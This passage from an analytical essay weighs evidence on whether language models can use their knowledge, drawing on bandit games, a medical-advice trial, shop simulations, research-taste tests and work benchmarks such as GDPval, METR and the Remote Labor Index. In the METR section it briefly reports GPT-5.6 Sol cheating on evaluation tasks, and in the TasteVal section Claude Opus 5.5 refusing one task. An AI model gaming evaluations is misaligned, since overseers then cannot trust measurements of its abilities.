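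The argument that models know more than they can use has three steps. A person who knew as much as a language model would achieve far more than any model has. Models do have the knowledge, because they can state it when someone asks. So models must lack something else that people need in order to use what they know.

In a well-known version of this argument, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked a scientist why models that had memorised nearly all human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He said that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the exchange. Its writer had joked in 2023 that models had made such discoveries but nobody had asked for them, and was less sure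 of this by 2025.

Patel later extended the complaint from discoveries to ordinary work. *Dwarkesh's problems with LLMs* (2025) quotes his essay, which calls it "genuinely hard to get normal humanlike labor out of LLMs". He blames abilities the models lack, above all the ability to learn on the job, rather than timid managers. According to Slashdot, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in March 2025 that models only fill in the blanks between known facts, while breakthroughs come from questioning those facts. If models lack something other than knowledge, making them larger and training them on more text may not supply it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has predicted that scaling models up a hundredfold would help but would not transform what they can do, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

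### What the discoveries of 2026 leave standing

Patel's original premise is no longer true, so people can no longer infer that models are missing an ability from a lack of discoveries. Models solved open problems in mathematics in 2026. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 98% of 50 unpublished, research-level physics problems.

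The claim survives in a narrower form, in that models may still waste their knowledge when they have to explore, draw facts out of another person, keep a plan going for months or make a judgement that nobody can mark as right or wrong. A mathematics problem usually states everything the solver needs, and a proof is either right or wrong, but many practical problems have neither advantage. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but is poor at working out what the user wanted.

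The first step of the argument is hard to test because nobody has ever had such a memory. People tend to remember what they have understood and used, so we probably imagine that a person who knows everything would also be very experienced. A model can learn a fact from text without ever having needed it. That might explain why it uses the fact badly, but it also makes the imaginary person a poor baseline for judging the model.

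### Working out the best move and not making it

The clearest evidence that models know more than they can use comes from a simple game called a bandit problem. A player repeatedly chooses between several buttons, each of which gives a random reward around its own average. The player doesn't know these averages and wants the largest total reward, but every press used to test a new button is one fewer for the best button found so far.

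*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five buttons. After five presses, red has given a reward of 0.5, blue 0.1 and orange −0.5. Green, pressed twice, has given 0.3 and 0.24. Nobody has pressed yellow.

A greedy player presses red again. A standard method called the upper confidence bound (UCB) gives each button a bonus for being little known. In a common version,

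score = average reward + √(2 × ln *t* ÷ *n*),

where *t* is the number of presses so far, *n* is how many of them went to that button, and ln is the natural logarithm. For red, this gives

0.5 + √(2 × 1.61 ÷ 1) = 0.5 + 1.79 = 2.29.

| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0.50 | 1.79 | 2.29 |
| Blue | 1 | 0.10 | 1.79 | 1.89 |
| Green | 2 | 0.27 | 1.27 | 1.54 |
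| Orange | 1 | −0.50 | 1.79 | 1.29 |
| Yellow | 0 | Unknown | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The bonus grows without limit as *n* approaches zero, so the method always tries an untouched button first, in this case yellow. If yellow's average reward is 2, the greedy player may never discover this.

Schmied and colleagues tested Gemma2, a family of small and medium-sized Google models from 2024. They told the largest version, with 27 billion parameters, to write out the UCB method, calculate the scores and act on them, in 64 games of 50 rounds each. It worked out the right button 87% of the time, but in those cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time and made the greedy choice 58% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives the greedy share as 64%.)

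Missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation for this, since the model's own working contained the right answer. But most of the gap was a failure to try something new. The researchers defined the greedy choice as the best-scoring button among those the model had already tried, so it could differ from the right choice only when the model hadn't yet tried the right button. In other games with ten buttons, the model tried only 6.5 of them on average in 50 presses. When the researchers made it try every button at the start, it did almost as well as UCB.

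Training can also reduce the problem. The researchers rewarded the smallest Gemma2 model for reasoning that led to good results, and it then explored more. In noughts and crosses, where winning every game gives an average score of 1, the same kind of training raised its average score against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75.

No people played these games, so the experiment can't show that people would have acted on their calculations more often. Schmied and colleagues expected larger models to behave similarly but didn't test any of the leading ones.

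A later comparison with people casts doubt on that expectation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which players explore unfamiliar game worlds and work out the rules. On 96% of the levels, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person tested. The games aren't bandit problems, but a model that generally explored too little could hardly have done so well.

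The score also depended heavily on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software preserved its earlier reasoning between requests. The 37-point difference had little to do with what the model could work out, so a tester who ran only the first version would have underestimated it. This supports a common reply to the whole argument, that models often appear unable to use their knowledge because the tester hasn't provided suitable tools or instructions.

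### Medical advice that doesn't reach the patient

A model can also reason well and still fail to help, because it has to convey what it knows in a conversation with someone who lacks that knowledge. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that tested this with 1,298 British adults. Each participant read one or two of ten medical stories and imagined experiencing the events at home. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

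Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each story, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, which was mostly internet search and their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the stories directly to the models.

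| Who named at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone, given the full story | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, at some point in its conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant, in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

People without a model did better. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people with one (interval 1.45 to 2.13). If about a third of the answers from model users were right, the odds for that group were 0.5, and the control group's were

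0.5 × 1.76 = 0.88, which is a probability of 0.88 ÷ 1.88 = 47%.

The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average. Participants did so about 43% of the time, with no clear difference between those who had a model and those who didn't.

The table shows that information was lost at two points. Participants often left out symptoms, so the models had less information than when they read the full story. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never added more symptoms. When a model did name a relevant condition, many participants failed to pick it out. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little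 better than picking at random from the model's suggestions.

The models themselves made some of the errors. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Neither a model nor a doctor can diagnose symptoms they haven't heard about, but part of a doctor's job is to ask about what patients leave out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new hospital outpatients. In 66 of them, the doctor's diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's account matched the one finally accepted. Asking the right questions is therefore a large part of using medical knowledge, and the models' 95% score didn't measure it. The British experiment had no group who could talk to a doctor, so it can't show how much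 better a doctor would have done.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) suggests that models have this weakness because they learn to continue the text in front of them, which teaches them to build on what is there but not to notice what is missing. This is a plausible argument rather than an experimental result, though a test of newer models is consistent with it. *PSEBench* (2026) asked models to assess reports of events that had put patients at risk. Leading models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually reached the right verdict but behaved inconsistently when they had to seek information. Open models such as DeepSeek-R1 were nearly as good as mid-tier closed models at reaching the verdict, but some scored as low as 36.5% at detecting that information was missing. Models with specialized medical training did worst.

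The age of the models is a bigger problem for Bean and colleagues' result. All three date from 2024, and companies have since tried to fix this fault. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises that the model asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. A model that reliably did this with patients would remove the first of the two losses, but it might not remove the second, since people would still have to recognise and follow good advice.

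The format of a test can also make models look worse than they are. In an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, the chatbot advised people to wait a day or two in more than half of the cases that doctors considered emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly repeated this test with five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Replacing exam-style questions with ordinary patient messages raised the share of correct advice from 63.6% to 70.1%, which still left the models wrong about three times in ten.

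### Running a shop

Running a small shop doesn't take rare knowledge. The owner has to order what sells, charge more than it costs, and remember which orders haven't arrived yet. The hard part for a model is to keep doing this for months.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates a business with one vending machine. The model can search for products, email suppliers and check its stock and bank balance. A second AI agent stands in for the person or robot who would fill the machine, set the prices and collect the cash. Every action moves the simulated clock forward, and the model can choose to wait until the next day.

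Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with $500 and finished with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. One person is a very weak baseline, so we can't conclude much from the average about whether models run shops better than people. In its worst run, Claude finished with less than $500. All the models had runs that failed, for instance because they misread a delivery date or forgot an order, and they rarely recovered. These bad runs are more informative than the average, because the same model had shown in other runs that it could make a profit.

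Anthropic tried the same thing with real goods in Project Vend. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office at a loss. Employees talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them. In a second phase later that year, newer Claude models with better tools and stricter procedures mostly stopped the losses. Anthropic changed the models and the tools together, so it is unclear which had caused the losses.

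*AutoVend* (October 2026) made the job harder. One model manages 20 simulated machines in places such as factories, campuses and offices, and supplies them from a shared warehouse. Demand differs from place to place, and stock earns nothing until it reaches a machine. Four of the five models tested did worse than a fixed rule for controlling stock.

A simple rule of this kind might be to refill any machine with fewer than ten cans left. Stock management textbooks are full of such rules, and a current model could explain one or write it as a program. Four of the models lost to a method they could probably have explained, which looks like the knowing-doing gap from the bandit games on a larger scale. The fifth model beat the rule, so the weakness isn't universal. The researchers also chose the rule to suit a shop they had designed, and they didn't test human managers, many of whom might have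 lost to it too.

Other work shows a similar shortfall. When the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, none met its standard for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### Choosing between research proposals

A shop owner can at least check the bank balance to see how the business is doing. A researcher choosing between projects may not learn for years whether the choice was good, and may never learn what they would have found in the project they rejected.

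Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models could make such choices in AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four experienced researchers scored each set from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and whose scorers felt strongly confident. A model then had to identify which proposal the researchers preferred in each of the 92 remaining pairs.

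The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs (about 55), compared with an estimated 77% (about 71) for another human researcher. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so Fable 5 did little better than guessing and clearly worse than the human estimate. Most other models, including some that lead on tests of practical work, scored close to 50%, and the full *TASTE* paper gives a range from about 41% to 60%.

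The human figure is uncertain. Baig and colleagues calculated it by comparing each preference with scores chosen at random from the two researchers who had not taken part in that discussion. A more common method gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs.

Fable 5's errors were also unevenly spread. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different research questions, or about 51, which leaves only about 4 correct among the other 18. The researchers found some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. A better instruction might fix that. The researchers also posted *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter objected that the models used little text to reason and had no web search, and that the people had only about ten minutes per proposal.

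Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, and point to Fable 5's 69% on pairs about different questions. They also warn that 92 pairs are too few to show much about which models are better.

The test measures agreement with researchers. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. The same problem affects *IdeaTaste* (2026), which had six models propose research from papers available in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models predicted the broad directions but did much worse on the specific approaches. Some of the ideas that nobody published may still have been good.

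Models have done much better where researchers can measure the outcome. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 chose a series of experiments on a fixed problem and saw the result of each one. It matched the best expert attempts with less than half as much computing power (a 2.3-fold advantage, interval 1.15 to 4.37). So models have some research judgement. They seem to do well when they see a result after each choice, but there is much less evidence that they can tell in advance which project is worth starting.

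### Whether people use their knowledge any better

People also fail to act on what they know. Management scholars wrote about a knowing-doing gap in companies long before anyone applied the phrase to language models. In the COVID-19 survey described in the first section, a quarter of those who had been willing to get vaccinated had not reported doing so by May 2021.

The control group in the medical experiment is an even closer parallel. They could search the internet, which holds at least as much medical knowledge as GPT-4o, but more than half of their answers named no relevant condition. Doctors have similar trouble using a model's knowledge. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. In another, radiologists with AI help read chest X-rays no better than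 those without it, and the AI alone again did best.

These results weaken the case that failing to use knowledge is a defect peculiar to models. To support that claim, researchers would have to show that models leave more of their knowledge unused than people do, and hardly any of the experiments above tried to. The experiments with bandit games and the 20-machine shop compared models with a formula or a fixed rule. *TASTE* compared them with people, but used people's opinions as the answer key.

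Even a clear result would not settle whether people or models are more useful. Suppose a person knows 100 relevant facts and uses half of them, while a model knows 1,000 and uses a tenth. The model leaves far more unused, but it still uses 100 facts, twice as many as the person.

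## The case that models solve practical problems as well as skilled people

People who credit models with practical skill judge them by finished work, such as proofs, reports and repaired programs, rather than by how much they know, just as a client judges a spreadsheet by whether it works. By late 2026, models had produced proofs that no mathematician had found, but the best model matched a professional on about one in six freelance projects.

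### Open problems in mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group covers one problem, the model solved or made progress on

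372 ÷ 4,000 = 9.3%

of them, or about one in eleven.

A mathematician who settled one open problem in eleven would have an extraordinary career, even though the same rate would be a terrible examination mark. The human baseline is everyone who had already worked on the problem, which may mean generations of specialists for a famous problem or two people for a few weeks for an obscure one. The release therefore shows that the model solved problems that specialists had not, but it doesn't show how a specialist would have done with the same list in the same time.

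The model had little help with most of the results, which came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing on average.

The figure of 4,000 matters because a list of successes can't show how reliable a model is. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions by an early version of GPT-6 Astra to problems in fields such as geometry and cryptography. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had paid to run the model on without success. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the model solved ten problems out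 of ten or ten out of a thousand.

Mathematics also suits models because a computer can check a proof. In August, the model rewrote each of its arguments in Lean, a language made for this purpose. Suppose someone wants to prove that two even numbers always add up to an even number. They write the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n*, and then

2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*),

which is twice a whole number and therefore even. Lean accepts the conclusion only if every step follows from the rules or from something already proved. A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians care about, but nobody has to trust the author's reasoning.

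Many, but not all, of the October manuscripts came with such a version. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of them because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A complete check in Lean would have caught the error. The three withdrawn manuscripts are 0.4% of the total.

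### Documents that professionals make

GDPval, a test that OpenAI introduced in 2025, covers more ordinary work than proving theorems. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. In one example on the website of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, the model has to draw a stage plan for a band. The plan must show each musician's microphone and loudspeaker, with numbered lists of the inputs and outputs.

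According to Epoch AI, the grader is an expert in the occupation who sees the task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a professional, and ranks them. The model wins, ties or loses each comparison.

Two scores are commonly used to summarize these verdicts, the win rate and the rate of wins plus ties. If a model wins 40 comparisons out of 100, ties 15 and loses 45, its 40% win rate makes it look worse than the professionals, but its 55% rate of wins plus ties makes it look better. A reader therefore needs to know which score a headline uses.

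Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons in September 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) examines this result with sample tasks. Artificial Analysis now runs its own version, which gives models Elo ratings. These ratings rank models by their results against one another, so they don't directly measure how often a model beats a professional.

An average also hides large differences between kinds of work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of the time when the task called for a PowerPoint presentation but only 14% when it called for plain text. Graders thought Claude was especially good at visual design, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy and calculation. Some of Claude's wins may reflect how good its documents looked. A client might also care about appearance, but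 would mind a wrong figure more.

### Measuring tasks by how long people need

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares models with people by the length of the tasks the models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a METR paper, introduced this measure and defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. Length here means how long the task takes skilled people, not how long the model works.

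METR first timed people with relevant expertise, mostly on software and AI research tasks. According to the blog emptysqua.re, METR paid them extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours. It then took the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which is less sensitive to one very slow person than an ordinary average is.

Next, METR ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to the results, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. The curve relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, so each doubling of a task's length has the same effect on the odds. It can be written as

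chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* = *s* × log₂(horizon ÷ task length),

and *s* measures how quickly the model gets worse as tasks get longer. When the task is exactly as long as the horizon, *x* is zero and the chance is 50%.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours, but an 80% horizon of only 1 hour and 3 minutes. These two figures determine the curve. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so *x* must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.39. Then

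*s* = 1.39 ÷ log₂(14.5 ÷ 1.05) = 1.39 ÷ 3.79 = 0.37.

For a task that takes a person four hours, *x* is 0.37 × log₂(14.5 ÷ 4) = 0.69, and the chance of success is 67%. A model credited with completing 14-hour tasks may therefore still fail about a third of four-hour ones.

A model that fails at a task half the time is not necessarily worse than a person. Some of the experts gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time, and METR used only the successful attempts to measure a task's length. Comparing a model with skilled people on a 14-hour task also requires knowing how often those people fail at it.

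The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which implies a doubling roughly every seven months. But METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its updated collection had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

In June 2026, METR could not give a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

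### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is much harder for models. Its 240 projects come from the freelance market and include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. They represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, or about 25 hours each on average. The projects are worth about $144,000 in total, an average of about $600 each.

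An agent receives the project and must produce everything the client asked for. Human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

When the index came out in late 2025, the best agent completed six projects, or 2.5%. In the July 2026 update, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 16.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, according to The Decoder. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* mentions that the newer models also ran in stronger software, so the improvement doesn't come from the models alone.

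### Why the three measures disagree

| Measure | Typical work | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Documents, spreadsheets and presentations; about 7 hours each | An expert prefers the model's version to a professional's, or calls a tie | GPT-5.2, December 2025: 70.9% |
| METR's time horizon | Software and AI research tasks; nearly all under 16 hours | The model submits a correct solution | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026: 50% at 14.5 hours |
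| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, many with drawings, video or sound; about 25 hours each | Evaluators rate the work at least as good as a professional's | Fable 5, July 2026: 16.1% |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test different kinds of work. A model that writes good reports may still be unable to tell whether an animation looks right or a building's parts fit together. A stricter pass mark can't explain most of the gap between their results, because both compare the model's work with a professional's and both can count a tie as success.

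A model's success rate also depends on the length of the task. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting through each hour's worth of work without a serious mistake, and never repairs one. It would have a 0.9⁷ = 48% chance of finishing a seven-hour task and a 0.9²⁵ = 7% chance of finishing a 25-hour project. With the same reliability, it would look like a match for professionals on a test of the shorter tasks and nearly useless on a test of the longer ones. Real models do repair some mistakes, and METR's curve falls more slowly than this, but the calculation shows why small gains in reliability could rapidly raise scores on long projects.

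All three measures probably overstate how well models could replace workers. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect models that improve on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to become more useful in practice too. But they argue that a high score would not mean a model could take over a whole job, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. Before the model starts, someone has already decided what the client needs and collected the files.

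### Choosing experiments more cheaply than experts

Research is less clearly defined, since a researcher has to decide what to try next. *TasteVal* measures this skill by how much computing each model or expert needed to reach a given score. If the best expert attempt took 20 hours on one processor and the model took 10, the model's multiplier is 2.

They combined the multipliers with a geometric mean, so a ratio and its inverse cancel out. A model that was four times as efficient as the expert on one task and a quarter as efficient on another would score √(4 × 0.25) = 1, equal to the expert overall.

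Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 covers seven of the eight tasks, because it refused to do the eighth. When the researchers scored everyone on the same seven, the multiplier was 2.25 (interval 1.16 to 4.29). The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks. An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly in pay, so a laboratory could run about 32 attempts by the model for the price of one by an expert.

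The advantage is mainly in efficiency. Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, but the quality of their final results has continued to double only about every 15 months.

The transcripts also show where experts were better. The strongest experts first measured how much a result varies when nothing changes, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Another leading model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result, although any model could explain why repeating it matters. This is a small example of the knowing-doing gap. Overall, Fable 5.1 performed about as well as the best experts (multiplier 1.68, interval 0.76 to 3.81).

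The experts showed no advantage in originality. The researchers classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component that was new to the published literature, and the experts' submissions contained none either. Of the classified submissions, 72% combined existing methods, 20% tuned a standard recipe and 8% modified a known method. These tasks, with 40 hours of computing each, may simply reward good combinations of known ideas.

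### Delegating research at OpenAI

*TasteVal*'s tasks had clean scores and a fixed budget. For evidence from everyday research, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on the agents that the company's own staff use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often the agents succeeded without human help:

| Kind of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
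|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

From August to mid-October, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they hand over. Such a change can move the average a lot. If half of all tasks were monitoring and half were this kind of coding, the success rate would be

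0.5 × 79% + 0.5 × 25% = 52%.

If researchers learned to delegate four monitoring tasks for each task of another kind, the figure would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents. The gain would come from the researchers' skill in choosing suitable work for them.

The October figure is also lower than METR's measure would suggest. Claude Opus 4.6's curve from eight months earlier implies a 67% success rate on four-hour tasks, while OpenAI's newer agents finished 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the models, tasks and standards of success differ. But METR chose tasks that it could hand to a stranger and score, while OpenAI's researchers delegate whatever comes up inside a large company's systems. If real work is messier than test questions, we would expect a gap in this direction.

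OpenAI estimated how long the tasks would take a person, but it did not give the same tasks to people and count how many they finished. An experienced researcher would probably finish most four-hour tasks, though perhaps not in four hours, and a new employee might need as much help as the agents do. More than half of the agents' successes on the longer tasks over six months involved at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

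The researchers value the agents. The Rundown AI reports that the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would rather lose 40% of their team than go without them for three months. However, interviewees complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had contributed to key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

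If agents do useful research, progress should speed up. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. The estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and Anthropic withheld from publication much of the evidence METR had found most useful.

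### Predicting what will happen

Forecasting falls between checkable and uncheckable work, because nobody can score a forecast until the outcome is known. Superforecasters do well on open questions about politics and economics, where they have to weigh incomplete evidence and decide how confident to be.

*TasteVal* tested a much narrower kind of forecasting. The researchers showed models the plans for 1,173 experiments, along with the scores of earlier experiments in the same series, and asked them to predict the next score. Simply repeating the last score gave an error of 0.61 on the researchers' scale. At least 0.21 of that was unavoidable, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. Models had closed half the gap, which puts their error at about

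0.61 − (0.61 − 0.21) ÷ 2 = 0.41.

The researchers compared the models with simple rules rather than with people. The experiments also came in series, so the models had recent scores to work from, which they wouldn't have for an election or a war. The result is evidence that models can predict the outcome of familiar technical work, but it doesn't show that they forecast world events as well as superforecasters.

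### What separates success from failure

Being able to check answers explains a good deal of models' success at practical problems. A model that can test its work can discard bad attempts, and a company can train it on millions of problems with known answers. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks with automatic tests, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

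People often provide the means of checking a model's work. The Decoder describes scientists who used agents to improve research software. The scientists set the goals and decided how to test the results, and the agents wrote the code. For a program that assembles genomes from short fragments, a researcher first built the tests, and GPT-5.5 then found changes that cut the running time by nearly 15%. The agent deserves credit for the improvement, but it relied on an expert having made the problem checkable.

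When *TasteVal* hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, this could be chance. The comparison also put the model at a disadvantage, because the experts had been able to see their scores. As the previous section described, models did little better than guessing when they predicted which safety proposals researchers preferred, and those proposals had no score.

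Code that passes its tests can also be poor work, since tests check only whether it works. METR (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions to real software problems passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time, but when METR reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand, none was ready to use as it stood. METR (2026) repeated the review with maintainers, who decide what goes into a shared program and have to look after it afterwards. Many of the solutions that had passed the automatic test were still not good enough for them to accept.

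Checkability can't be the whole explanation, though. OpenAI's agents succeeded only a quarter of the time at writing code that serves models to users, even though such code either runs or doesn't. They succeeded more than three times as often at watching training runs, which takes more judgement about what looks wrong. A likely reason is that new code has to fit a large system whose quirks its engineers know and may never have written down, whereas a training run's own records contain most of what someone needs to tell that it's failing.

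Task length seems to matter less than it once did. In March, OpenAI's agents were a little over half as successful on longer tasks as on shorter ones, and by October they were about three quarters as successful. The Remote Labor Index suggests that projects lasting several days are still much harder, but those projects also differ in subject, so length may not be the main cause.

The tests are least informative about work that depends on other people. *TasteVal* required no real-time coordination with other agents, and the projects in the Remote Labor Index are self-contained. High scores on such solitary work are weak evidence that a model could do the job of a freelance architect, who has to find out what the client dislikes about a design, or a manager, who has to get two departments to share a budget. In the medical experiment described earlier, models that could diagnose a written case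 failed to help the person describing it.

### Typical people and specialists

The case for models is very strong when they are compared with a typical person. Most adults could not write a professional stage plan or repair an unfamiliar program, and hardly any could improve a mathematical theorem. Even Fable 5, which scored 16.1% on the Remote Labor Index, would probably beat someone with no training, who would have to produce architectural drawings in one project and animation in the next. None of the three measures included untrained people, because nobody would hire them for this work.

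Whether models do as well as specialists depends on the job. Models have solved problems that mathematicians had not, and Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than experts did in their best attempts. In July, professionals still did better work than models on about five out of six whole freelance projects.

These comparisons also understate how unusual models are. GDPval compares one model with professionals from 44 occupations, each working in their own field. Professionals working outside their field, such as a nurse doing an accountant's work, would lose nearly every comparison. No person has the model's breadth, which is valuable to someone who needs a little help with many things but much less so to a hospital that wants one excellent nurse.

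### Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over

Companies can train models more easily on tasks with clear answers, so it matters a lot whether the resulting skills carry over to tasks without clear answers. Tadepalli proposed persuasion as a test of this, because there is no answer key for which argument is best.

The contests with debaters give this idea some support, because the models that beat them were general-purpose systems. Reward modelling made leading commercial models only slightly more persuasive, so most of their persuasiveness seems to have come from their ordinary training. Among models with identical training in conversation, larger ones were more persuasive, which suggests that general ability helps.

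But persuasion in a laboratory is easier to score than it looks. Even when there is no single correct argument, people can rate their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a ten-minute chat. Companies also train chatbots on people's preferences between answers, which may directly reward clear and convincing explanations. This could make a model persuasive even if its training in mathematics and programming didn't help.

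The models' lead over debaters also depended on writing quickly and at length. Fast recall and fluent writing seem to carry over from one task to another, but there is less evidence that judgement does. Winning over a paid participant is also easier than getting a voter to answer a text.

Even within persuasion, skill at one task doesn't always carry over to another. In the petition experiments, the conversations that most raised support for a cause were generally not the ones that produced the most signatures. This suggests that a model's ability to write a proof in Lean is a poor guide to how well it would negotiate a lease.
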